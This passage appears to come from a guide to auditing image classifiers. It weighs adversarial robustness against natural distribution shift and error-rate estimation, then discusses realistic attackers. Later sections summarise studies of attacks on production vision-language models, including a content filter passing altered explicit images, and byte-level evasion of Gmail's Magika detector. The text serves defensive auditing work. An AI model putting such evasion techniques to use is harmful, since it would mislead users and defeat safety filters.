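A training method can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse if it lowers ordinary accuracy enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in a model's accuracy under the shift when a developer applies the method.

The table shows how well two kinds of resistance to altered images correlated with effective robustness on unaltered images. ImageNetV2 is a second test set that researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Corruptions are changes such as blur, noise and simulated fog.

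| Unaltered test images | Correlation with resistance to attacks | Correlation with resistance to corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.26 | −0.01 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The highest correlation for attacks, 0.36, accounts for only about 13% of the variation between models. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found no correlation.

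They found two exceptions. The first was a test that took groups of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people and counted a model as wrong if it misclassified any frame in the group. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But among the ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. Adversarial training made predictions steadier from frame to frame, but on average it reduced accuracy by more than the added steadiness made up for. The second exception was ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on this set, so it was more accurate there than the same model without the training.

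These attacks used gradients and l-infinity budgets of at most 2/255, or about 0.008, far below the 0.05 common in query searches. The study also measured accuracy but did not measure confidence, so it does not show whether a count of confident errors from a query search would predict confident errors in use any better. There is no obvious reason to expect it to, since the count also depends on how strong the search is and on any defence that distorts the scores.

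### Adversarial training and spurious features

The negative correlation on ObjectNet may arise because adversarial training makes a model rely more on *spurious features*. These are features, such as water behind a seabird, that go along with the label in the training data without determining it. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that adversarial training can have this effect.

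Their argument uses a model whose output is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ. An attacker with budget ε can shift that output by at most

$$\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

where *p* is the norm that limits the attack. For an l2 attack, *q* is also 2. For an l-infinity attack, *q* is 1, so the limit depends on the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a bird's shape and its background have the same scale and predict the label about equally well in training. A model that uses only shape, with a weight of 1, can be shifted by ε under either norm. If it splits the weight into 0.5 for shape and 0.5 for background, the largest l2 shift drops to 0.71ε, because the attacker now has to spread the budget over two features. The l-infinity shift stays at ε. Using the background helps against an l-infinity attack only if that feature has a larger scale. At twice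 the scale, a weight of 0.25 does the same work, and the largest shift is 0.75ε.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained networks, covering two ResNet sizes, two norms and five budgets per norm. Using ImageNet-9, which has objects pasted onto new backgrounds, they measured how much accuracy drops when the background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained against l2 attacks and in five of the ten trained against l-infinity attacks. One l2 network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. On Waterbirds, where 95% of the training pictures show land birds on land or water birds on water, all ten l2 networks and six of the l-infinity networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when the backgrounds were swapped.

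The evidence from ObjectNet is less convincing. Moayeri and colleagues found that the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for adversarially trained networks, and took this as a sign that broken background cues were hurting them. But the ratio can also be lower because a network is less accurate overall. Suppose the shift to ObjectNet divides every network's odds of a correct answer by five. A network with 80% ImageNet accuracy would then score 44% on ObjectNet, and one with 60% would score 23%. Their ratios would be 0.56 and 0.38, even if both networks used backgrounds in the same way. Taori and colleagues' fitted line avoids most of this problem. The tests with swapped backgrounds are better evidence because they change the background directly.

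Spurious features can also protect against attacks. When Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 training images red or green according to their class, networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the same tints. An auditor comparing these networks by their adversarial errors on those images would therefore have preferred the ones that relied more on the tint.

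In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied linear classifiers on artificial data and found that training on l-infinity perturbations can instead reduce reliance on a spurious feature when that feature's link to the label is moderate. When the link was very strong, the benefit remained if the true feature was easy to learn. Nobody has shown which of these cases real photographs resemble.

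Fine-tuning newer models to resist attacks can still make them less accurate on some realistic photographs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 models that combine vision and language, including ordinary CLIP models and versions fine-tuned to resist attacks. The fine-tuned versions had comparable accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images but did worse on ImageNet-A, with 34.2% accuracy, and on photographs of objects with misleading words stuck to them, with 31.6%. Both test sets contain only pictures that a camera could take, and a shop's photographs may well include a box with the wrong word on it.

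### Studies that find a strong correlation

Other large studies report that robustness in one setting predicts robustness in another. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) evaluated 706 models, nearly all trained to resist attacks, under 23 kinds of distribution shift. For most of the shifts, accuracy under attack on the original test data closely predicted accuracy under attack on the shifted data, with an *R*² above 0.9. On the benchmark's website, Li and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier correlation based on 39 models and three shifts.

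Both measures in this result were taken under attack, so a developer can use it to judge whether a defence will still work against an attacker when the photographs change. Li and colleagues also compared accuracy under attack with accuracy on shifted data without an attack. They found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. Four of their CIFAR-10 networks show how much the two accuracies can differ. The first two come from methods designed to withstand corruptions, and the last two were adversarially trained.

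| Network | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, shifted images | Accuracy under attack, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% |
| BDM, WideResNet-70 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34 | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% |

CARD-Deck is the most accurate of the four classifiers on shifted images, but a search for adversarial errors would succeed on nearly every image. If nobody attacks the service, CARD-Deck is the best choice.

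Corrupted images fall between attacks and new photographs in how closely they resemble ordinary use. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy under attack correlated fairly well with accuracy under every kind of corruption except altered contrast. The comparison did not separate robustness from general quality, so some of the correlation may exist only because better designs do better on both tests. But part of it probably does reflect robustness. Li and colleagues attribute the more predictable behaviour of adversarially trained networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to the training itself, which limits the damage that corruption does.

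The studies are consistent because they compare different things. Resistance to attacks predicts resistance to similar attacks on other data. It is also somewhat related to how well a model handles noise, blur and the small changes between video frames, which alter an image slightly, as attacks do. It does little to predict how well a model handles photographs with new backgrounds, angles or objects. An auditor of a camera system that often works in poor light could reasonably treat a high count of adversarial errors as a warning. For a service whose users upload their own photographs, the count is almost useless for predicting accuracy.

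A small set of labelled photographs from the new setting is a better guide. Failing that, a test on another natural shift may help. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models and found that methods that help with one shift tend to help with others, though none of the shifts were attacks. Training data also matters a great deal. According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), CLIP's effective robustness on sketches and other renditions depended on the kinds of pictures in its training set.

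### Chance changes and the nearest error

Adversarial training also gives a rough test of whether adversarial and natural errors share causes. It removes many adversarial errors, so if the causes were the same, natural errors should become rarer too, but on new photographs they mostly don't. Individual errors could still have a common cause, and some auditors use the distance to the nearest adversarial error as a general measure of how fragile a prediction is.

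Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that this distance is a poor measure of how a prediction will hold up against chance changes, such as measurement errors. What matters for chance changes is the probability that the label flips:

$$P(x) = \int \mathbf{1}\bigl[F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)\bigr]\; p_x(\delta)\, d\delta$$

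Here *F* gives the predicted label and *p<sub>x</sub>* describes which changes δ are likely for the input *x*. The distance to the nearest error does not measure how many directions lead to an error or how likely changes in those directions are.

One of their examples is a simple rule that answers "yes" only if two measurements are both above their limits. Suppose each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For an input that is 1 above one limit and far above the other, the answer flips with a probability of 16%. For an input that is 1 above both limits, the probability is 29%, because noise in either measurement can flip the answer. The nearest error is the same distance away in both cases. If the boundary were flat and the noise were the same for every input, distance and flip probability would rank inputs the same way. Ford and colleagues' argument about noise starts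 from that case.

Scher and Trügler also tested a small network that predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria will be below 10 km. Its ten inputs are weather variables from a data set that gives ten alternative estimates for each hour, so the researchers could work out the input uncertainty for each forecast. The chance that this uncertainty would flip the prediction was almost zero for a large share of forecasts and never exceeded 50%. Measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial error could not have revealed either fact. In two simpler data sets, ranking predictions by this distance gave a partly different order from ranking them by flip probability.

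An auditor can estimate the flip probability as in the earlier test with noisy copies, but with changes drawn from a realistic model. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of samples, not the number of pixels. With 1,000 queries and a true flip rate of 2%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points for an image of any size. Scher and Trügler therefore seem too pessimistic when they say that this approach is bound to fail for inputs with many values, such as images, because exploring the space would take too many samples. Very rare flips do need many more queries. The hardest part is describing realistic changes, since a photograph can vary in ways that are much harder to model than a thermometer's error. Even a good estimate will miss stable errors, such as those on the retinal scans in Kalita and Singh's tests.

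### Generated tests and their labels

Software testers have tried to get closer to ordinary use by generating whole new inputs. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked whether these inputs make sense to people. They ran five generators on MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and ImageNet photographs, and kept the inputs that the classifier labelled differently from the search's starting picture. Two automatic checkers tested whether each input belonged to the task, and 220 people recruited online said what they saw, with two people per picture.

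DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal settings of a model that generates pictures. DeepJanus moves the control points of a digit's outline and redraws the digit. The automatic checkers accepted 84% of the inputs. Acceptance means only that a picture looks like some member of the data set. For the misclassification to count as an error, the picture must also keep its original label. The table gives the share of pictures that kept their label, among those that people judged valid.

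| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 93% | 9% | Not tested |

For house numbers, the average was 38%. In most of the remaining cases, the generator had turned one digit into another, and the classifier may have been right about the new digit. The two judges agreed that 67 of the 100 house numbers Sinvad generated were valid, but only about six of those still showed the original digit, so reporting all 100 as errors would have been wrong in most cases.

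The automatic checkers matched human judgement 78% of the time and did worst where an auditor would most want help, so checkers of this kind can't replace the oracle. The checkers accepted every ImageNet picture from Sinvad, while people rejected 40% of the ones they agreed on. The checkers also rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, many of which people could read.

The figures come from a narrow test in which every search started from a picture of a 5 or a pizza. Each generator produced only 20 ImageNet pictures, so the 100% for Feature Perturbations is weak evidence. Still, the results on digits suggest a trade-off between keeping the label and producing realistic pictures. Small pixel changes usually keep the label on MNIST, but Riccio and Tonella note that such changes rarely occur in the field unless a camera malfunctions, and they consider these tests more relevant to security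 than to ordinary function. Generators that make more natural changes produce pictures closer to those in use, but they often change the label too.

### From errors found to an error rate

The number of errors a search finds does not measure how often users will meet similar errors. Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries to fool an undefended ResNet-50, so 3,000 queries at that rate would produce about 41 errors. The attack could produce as many errors in a network that misclassifies one ordinary photograph in four as in one that misclassifies one in 10,000.

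Random sampling answers the question directly, though it needs far more labels. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 inputs at random from those that a service receives, an oracle labels them all, and none is a confident error. If the true rate of confident errors is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)<sup>3000</sup>. That chance equals 5% when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

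If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly sampled inputs from ordinary use and finds no confident errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about 0.1%. A service that handles a million inputs a day could still make up to about 1,000 confident errors daily. If the true rate is 0.01%, a sample of 3,000 will contain no confident errors 74% of the time, and the auditor will have no example to study.

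The limit also depends on label quality and the choice of denominator. If the oracle overlooks one error in five, the limit rises to 0.125%. If only 2,000 of the 3,000 predictions were above the confidence threshold, the limit for those predictions is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The limit applies only to the period and place the inputs came from, such as last winter or a single hospital.

An auditor who would rather spend labels where errors seem likely can still recover the overall rate with *importance weighting*. Each error counts for more if the search was unlikely to select it, and for less if the search favoured it:

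$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if input *x<sub>i</sub>* is a confident error and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability of drawing that input in ordinary use, and *q* is the probability that the auditor's method draws it.

An auditor might have a pool of 100,000 inputs that represents ordinary use, 5,000 of which a distance search has marked as easy to flip. The auditor labels 100 random inputs from the marked group and 100 from the rest. Each marked input makes up 1/100,000 of the pool but has a 1/10,000 chance of selection at each draw, so its weight is the first fraction divided by the second, or 0.1. The same calculation gives each unmarked input a weight of 1.9.

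| Group | Inputs | Labelled | Errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to flip | 5,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| The rest | 95,000 | 100 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Total | 100,000 | 200 | 21 | | 3.9 |

The raw error rate among the labelled inputs is 21/200, or 10.5%. The weighted estimate is 3.9/200, or 1.95%, which is less than a fifth as high. This estimate depends heavily on a single error in the larger group, which contributes almost half of it. With no errors in that group, the estimate would be 1.0%, and with two it would be 2.9%.

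The formula works only if the auditor knows *q* for each input and every input that could be an error has some chance of selection. Many searches don't meet these conditions. If an auditor ranks 100,000 inputs and labels only the top 100, the other 99,900 have no chance of selection. Finding 20 errors in those 100 proves that the pool's error rate is at least 20/100,000, or 0.02%, but sets no useful upper limit. A standardized discovery ratio has the same restriction because it covers only the labelled inputs.

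Reweighting cannot turn Square Attack's success rate on altered inputs into a failure rate for ordinary use. The formula requires the probability that a user will send a photograph with a particular pattern of coloured squares on it, which is unknown and probably close to zero. It also requires the probability that Square Attack would arrive at exactly that pattern, which is just as hard to work out. An auditor who wants both examples of errors and a failure rate should mix random draws into the search from the start, and record each input's chance of selection before sending it to the oracle.

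### Judging an error that a search has found

An adversarial error can still be a useful lead. Suppose a scan shows disease, and a search finds that changing a small region in the corner switches the classifier's answer from "diseased" to "healthy" at 0.96 confidence.

The auditor should first confirm the true label. A radiologist looks at the altered scan without knowing the classifier's output or which region changed. If the radiologist can no longer see the disease, or can't tell, the auditor drops the case or marks it as ambiguous.

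Next, the auditor looks for the same fault in unaltered inputs, which requires a testable guess about the cause. The corner of a scan often carries a metal marker or printed text, and Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks for detecting pneumonia relied on markers specific to one hospital. To test whether a marker causes the error, the auditor collects 200 unaltered scans of diseased patients with a marker in that corner and 200 similar scans without one. If the classifier confidently calls 18 of the first group healthy and four of the second, the rates are 9% and 2%, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If the rates are about equal, the guess was wrong. After a few wrong guesses, the auditor should record the error as one that only a search has produced.

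The third step is to estimate how common the affected inputs are, using a random sample of the service's own records. Hand-picked scans were fine for testing the cause, but they can't be used to estimate how often the marker appears. If 30 of 1,000 recent scans show disease and have the marker, the fault adds confident errors on about 3% × 7% = 0.21% of scans. A hospital network that processes 50,000 scans a year would then see about 105 extra errors. With samples of this size, the real number could be anywhere from a few dozen to more than 200, so a larger sample may be worth paying for before anyone decides on an expensive repair.

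Finally, the auditor estimates the harm, which depends on what happens after the classifier answers. If a doctor reads every scan, some of the 105 patients will come to little harm. If doctors see only cases below 0.90 confidence, nobody will check these scans, and treatment could be delayed until the patient returns with worse symptoms. Another fault might make the classifier confuse two harmless findings 5,000 times a year, but both findings lead to the same advice. The marker fault should therefore be fixed first, even though it causes far fewer errors.

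## Whether real attackers would exploit the errors found

An error that is rare in ordinary use does little harm unless someone looks for it. A spammer who finds one message that a filter wrongly lets through can send it a million times. When someone gains from a classifier's mistakes, an auditor has to ask how that person would look for them, and whether their method would resemble a query search for small changes to inputs.

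### How much freedom attackers have

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes tiny. They distinguish five situations by what the attacker can submit:

- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker starts from a given input, and people must be unable to tell the altered version from the original.
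- **Content-preserving change.** The alteration can be obvious if the content survives. Viewers of an illegally streamed boxing match will put up with odd cropping.
- **Non-suspicious input.** Anything that looks real will do. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards don't notice.
- **Content-constrained input.** The input must carry a payload. Spam has to advertise something, and malware has to run.
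- **Unconstrained input.** Anything at all will do, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to change an input imperceptibly, and found no compelling example. A less visible change often helps, because the attack may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who can't hide the change can usually make a visible one or start from a different input. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

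The difference matters for audits because a classifier can resist small changes and still fail on crude ones. One network for MNIST digits had withstood every published attack within an l-infinity distance of 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across each digit, they needed a median of six queries to find an error, and people could still read the digits.

Some attackers can submit ordinary inputs, without altering them, and wait for a mistake. The paper calls this a *test set attack*. If a filter misses 1% of spam, about 10,000 of a million spam messages get through. Many defences against small changes to inputs raise the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack easier.

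Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, separately writes that he thinks the share of possible inputs that cause errors usually matters less for security than whether the errors are easy to find, common to many models and repeatable. A one-step gradient attack can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet those images fool most undefended models very reliably. Finding no confident errors in a random sample of 3,000 inputs is therefore reassuring about ordinary use but gives almost no evidence about what an attacker could find. For each error found, an auditor should record whether the same change works again the next day, from another account and on other inputs.

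### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals use the methods researchers study. They found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They then examined data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022 and had passed to human experts. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades.

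The experts received only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so this evidence doesn't cover phishing pages that it confidently classified as harmless. A finished page also rarely shows how its maker arrived at it, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that attackers never compute gradients. Even if attackers never did, that wouldn't rule out query searches, which need no gradients from the target.

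The second case, Facebook's spam detector, shows why a query search may fail against a whole system even if it works against the model inside. The detector has four layers, and the first ones block attacks that depend on volume, including repeated queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The detector's response combines results from several layers and comes after a delay, so an attacker may not know which input caused it.

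The third case was a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, and a criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach. Researchers rarely count this kind of effort. Among 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none included people's time.

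Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. About 35% described systems that met the basic conditions for a black-box attack, and 4% described systems that met those for a white-box attack. The table compares the number of queries outsiders can send with the number that published black-box attacks needed, according to an earlier overview. The other 19.1% of participants did not answer.

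| Queries | Participants whose systems allow this many | Papers whose attacks needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly study query limits that are rare in practice, where access tends to be either very restricted or unrestricted. Newer searches have narrowed this gap by needing fewer queries. DPAttack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 55% of pictures within 50 queries, so a limit just under 100 no longer protects an image classifier of that kind. However, their survey measured access but not motive, and many of the systems with unlimited queries may have no users who would gain from an error.

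The doubts are strongest for network intrusion detection systems, which monitor traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally can't query these systems. Traffic measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely, as a search can with pixels. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that earlier assessments ignored how often operators update their models, and an update can undo an attack built on the old version. Both papers cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no gradient attacks are known, so they are not independent evidence on that point.

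### Whether ordinary security controls are enough

Even where an attack is possible, a more robust classifier may not be the best protection. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the cost of attacks with the accuracy that robust training gives up. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that come from attackers, and *r* the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error. Leaving training costs aside, their break-even equation can be rearranged to give the largest loss of accuracy *z* worth accepting:

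$$z = \frac{r\,p\,A}{1 - p + r\,p}$$

With 95% accuracy, 1% of inputs from attackers and equal costs, the acceptable loss in accuracy, *z*, is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points. If it costs 100 times as much but only one input in 100,000 comes from an attacker, the acceptable loss is about 0.1 points. All these figures overstate the acceptable loss, because the equation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that attacks on the robust model cause errors no more often than ordinary inputs do.

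Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Three involved copied or leaked data and models. In the costliest of the other five, fraudsters obtained $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese tax office. Registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have prevented much of the fraud. In another case, researchers fooled a model inside a commercial spam filter, but the filter's other checks still worked. A printed patch can hide a face from recognition software, but guards can see the patch.

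A robust model was one of the few workable remedies in one case, an antivirus product that anyone could install and study at home for as long as they liked. Raff and colleagues also advise banks, governments and companies that supply models for other firms' products to take robustness seriously. Their sample is small and can't include attacks that nobody noticed. It therefore supports checking ordinary controls first, but doesn't show that confident errors are safe to ignore.

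### When a person and a model see different pictures

Attackers now have something to gain from changes that people can't see, because millions of people ask vision-language models whether a news photograph is real or which product to buy. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that a person still saw the original while the model answered as if it had received a different one. They tested six production models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

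Zhang and colleagues built transfer attacks from the gradients of public image models, mostly within an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They did not search by sending queries.

The attack works only if the person reading the model's answer trusts it. A shopper who notices strange patterns on a photograph of a watch may doubt the model's recommendation. If the photograph looks normal, the shopper assumes that the recommendation was based on the same watch. In one test, Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of a $50 watch, and the models then recommended it over a $440 one that they had preferred before. An attacker who alters a stop sign has much less need to hide the change, because no one reads the classifier's answer and decides whether to trust it.

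In a larger test, they altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake each person for each of the other nine. This gave 90 pictures. The GPT and Claude models refuse to identify people, which left four models:

| Model | Named the intended wrong person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
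| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The last column can include answers that named nobody, so it overstates how often the models made a false identification.

Another test used eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing, with five attempts per picture. The share of answers that called the event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. Given a picture of an acne drug that can cause birth defects, five of the six main models said in all five attempts that it was safe in pregnancy. That picture needed a budget four times as large, probably because the models could read the text on the box.

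The paper's summary gives success rates of 22% to 100% across six models, but the lowest and highest rates come from different tasks. The 22% is the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Pro named the intended person. The 100% comes from a content-filter test, in which an image generator agreed to process all 50 altered versions of explicit pictures after refusing the originals. An attacker trying to get past a content filter has little need for an invisible change, because people who post forbidden pictures want others to recognise the content, and some visible noise would not prevent that.

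These answers were worded confidently, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure the models' probabilities, so it is unknown how many would count as confident errors. Attentive users can sometimes see the alteration in high-resolution pictures, and a long answer may reveal the attack. One model, asked about a box of painkillers, went on to name a different drug. But an attacker can try several pictures in a private account and publish only the one that works, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often than these figures show.

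The study shows that such attacks are possible but does not report any by criminals. Zhang and colleagues told xAI, which runs Grok, about their findings in February 2026 and received no reply. For an auditor, a query search alone is a poor test of these models, because an attacker can use fewer queries by building pictures on public models and then checking them with a few queries.

### A malware detector in production

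The second case comes from Gmail. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Google uses a small neural network called Magika to help identify each file's type and send it to a scanner for that type. If Magika gets the type wrong, a malicious file can go to a scanner not built to recognise it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested Magika with Google's permission.

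The researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of files in tests on seven common formats by changing 13 bytes, without damaging the files. They also got one malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. To do this, they had to get past several other checks, in ways that might keep some recipients from opening the file. The 90% failure rate therefore applies to Magika, not to Gmail as a whole.

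Like the altered pictures, these files were made using gradients rather than a query search. This was possible because Google had published Magika as open-source software and Gmail was using the same weights. Nasr and colleagues agree that real attackers rarely use such methods, because something easier usually exists. But here, fooling the component that sorted the files was easier than hiding malware from a specialised scanner.

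The attacker did not have to keep the change small, because nobody inspects an attachment's bytes by eye, and a file that does harm when opened is still malware however many bytes have changed. The figure of 13 bytes indicates how fragile the component was, but an audit limited to 13-byte changes would have understated what an attacker could do.

Retraining the model and keeping the new weights private gave limited protection. Attacks that changed ten bytes and were built on one substitute still fooled another copy 35% of the time, and using more substitutes raised the rate. The researchers then added a step that scrambles the input with a secret key before the network processes it. Against this version, even an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a long enough query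 search could still get past it.

### When a query search is a fair model of an attacker

In both cases, the attacker could study a similar or identical model in private. A query-only search represents someone who lacks such a model and has to learn from the service's answers. It is a realistic test under four conditions:

- The attacker can send many inputs cheaply.
- The answers are informative, which means they arrive promptly and clearly relate to the input just sent.
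- Failed attempts carry little risk.
- The attacker gains from an input that looks unaltered. Otherwise a visible change or a different input is usually easier.

Penalties can make a search impractical even when it needs few queries. Suppose each upload that a platform catches has a 1% chance of getting the account closed. RayS had a median of 244 caught queries in the earlier comparison, and an attacker with one account would keep it through that many only about 9% of the time (0.99<sup>244</sup>). An attacker whose crude, visible change works on the sixth attempt is caught only five times and would keep the account 95% of the time.

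The table applies the conditions to three typical systems.

| Condition | Photo-labelling service | Content filter | Medical image reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cheap inputs | Yes, for any customer | Yes, until the platform reacts | Seldom, for outsiders |
| Informative answers | Yes, usually with scores | Often only "accepted" or "removed" | Hospital staff may see scores, but outsiders rarely do |
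| Little risk from failure | Yes | No, if the platform bans accounts | No, because records identify the sender |
| Gain from looking unaltered | Only if someone else relies on the label | Usually small | Yes, if a doctor may look at the scan |

A photo-labelling service is the easiest of the three to search for errors, but most customers label their own pictures and gain nothing from a mistake. A seller could gain from one if an online marketplace used the labels to rank products. The seller could search from a private account, where failed attempts would only add query fees and time, and then upload only the picture that worked. That picture would have to look normal to buyers, so a search that uses scores and keeps the change small is a good model of this attack.

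People have much stronger reasons to fool a content filter, but a long search for a tiny change is usually the wrong way to test one. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone after the first forbidden upload. An auditor should therefore make only a few attempts per account, use only the accept-or-remove decision, and concentrate on visible changes that preserve the content. If the filter's vendor also sells it through a public interface, attackers can practise there without risking their accounts, and a longer search becomes realistic.

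A dishonest clinic might gain from fooling a medical image classifier if an insurer used it to check scans before paying for treatment. The clinic could then be paid for treating healthy patients. Its scans would have to look genuine, because the insurer's doctors might examine them later. Each claim also takes time and carries a patient's name, and a series of rejected claims could prompt an investigation. Submitting a sick patient's scan under a healthy patient's name would be much less work. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals, where changing a patient's record takes less effort than altering the scan unnoticed.

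A query search would become plausible if the clinic could buy the same classifier and practise on it. Even then, if the insurer's doctors review every result with confidence below 0.90, the clinic needs an error with confidence of at least 0.90. A search that stops at the decision boundary would produce a low-confidence result, which a doctor would review.
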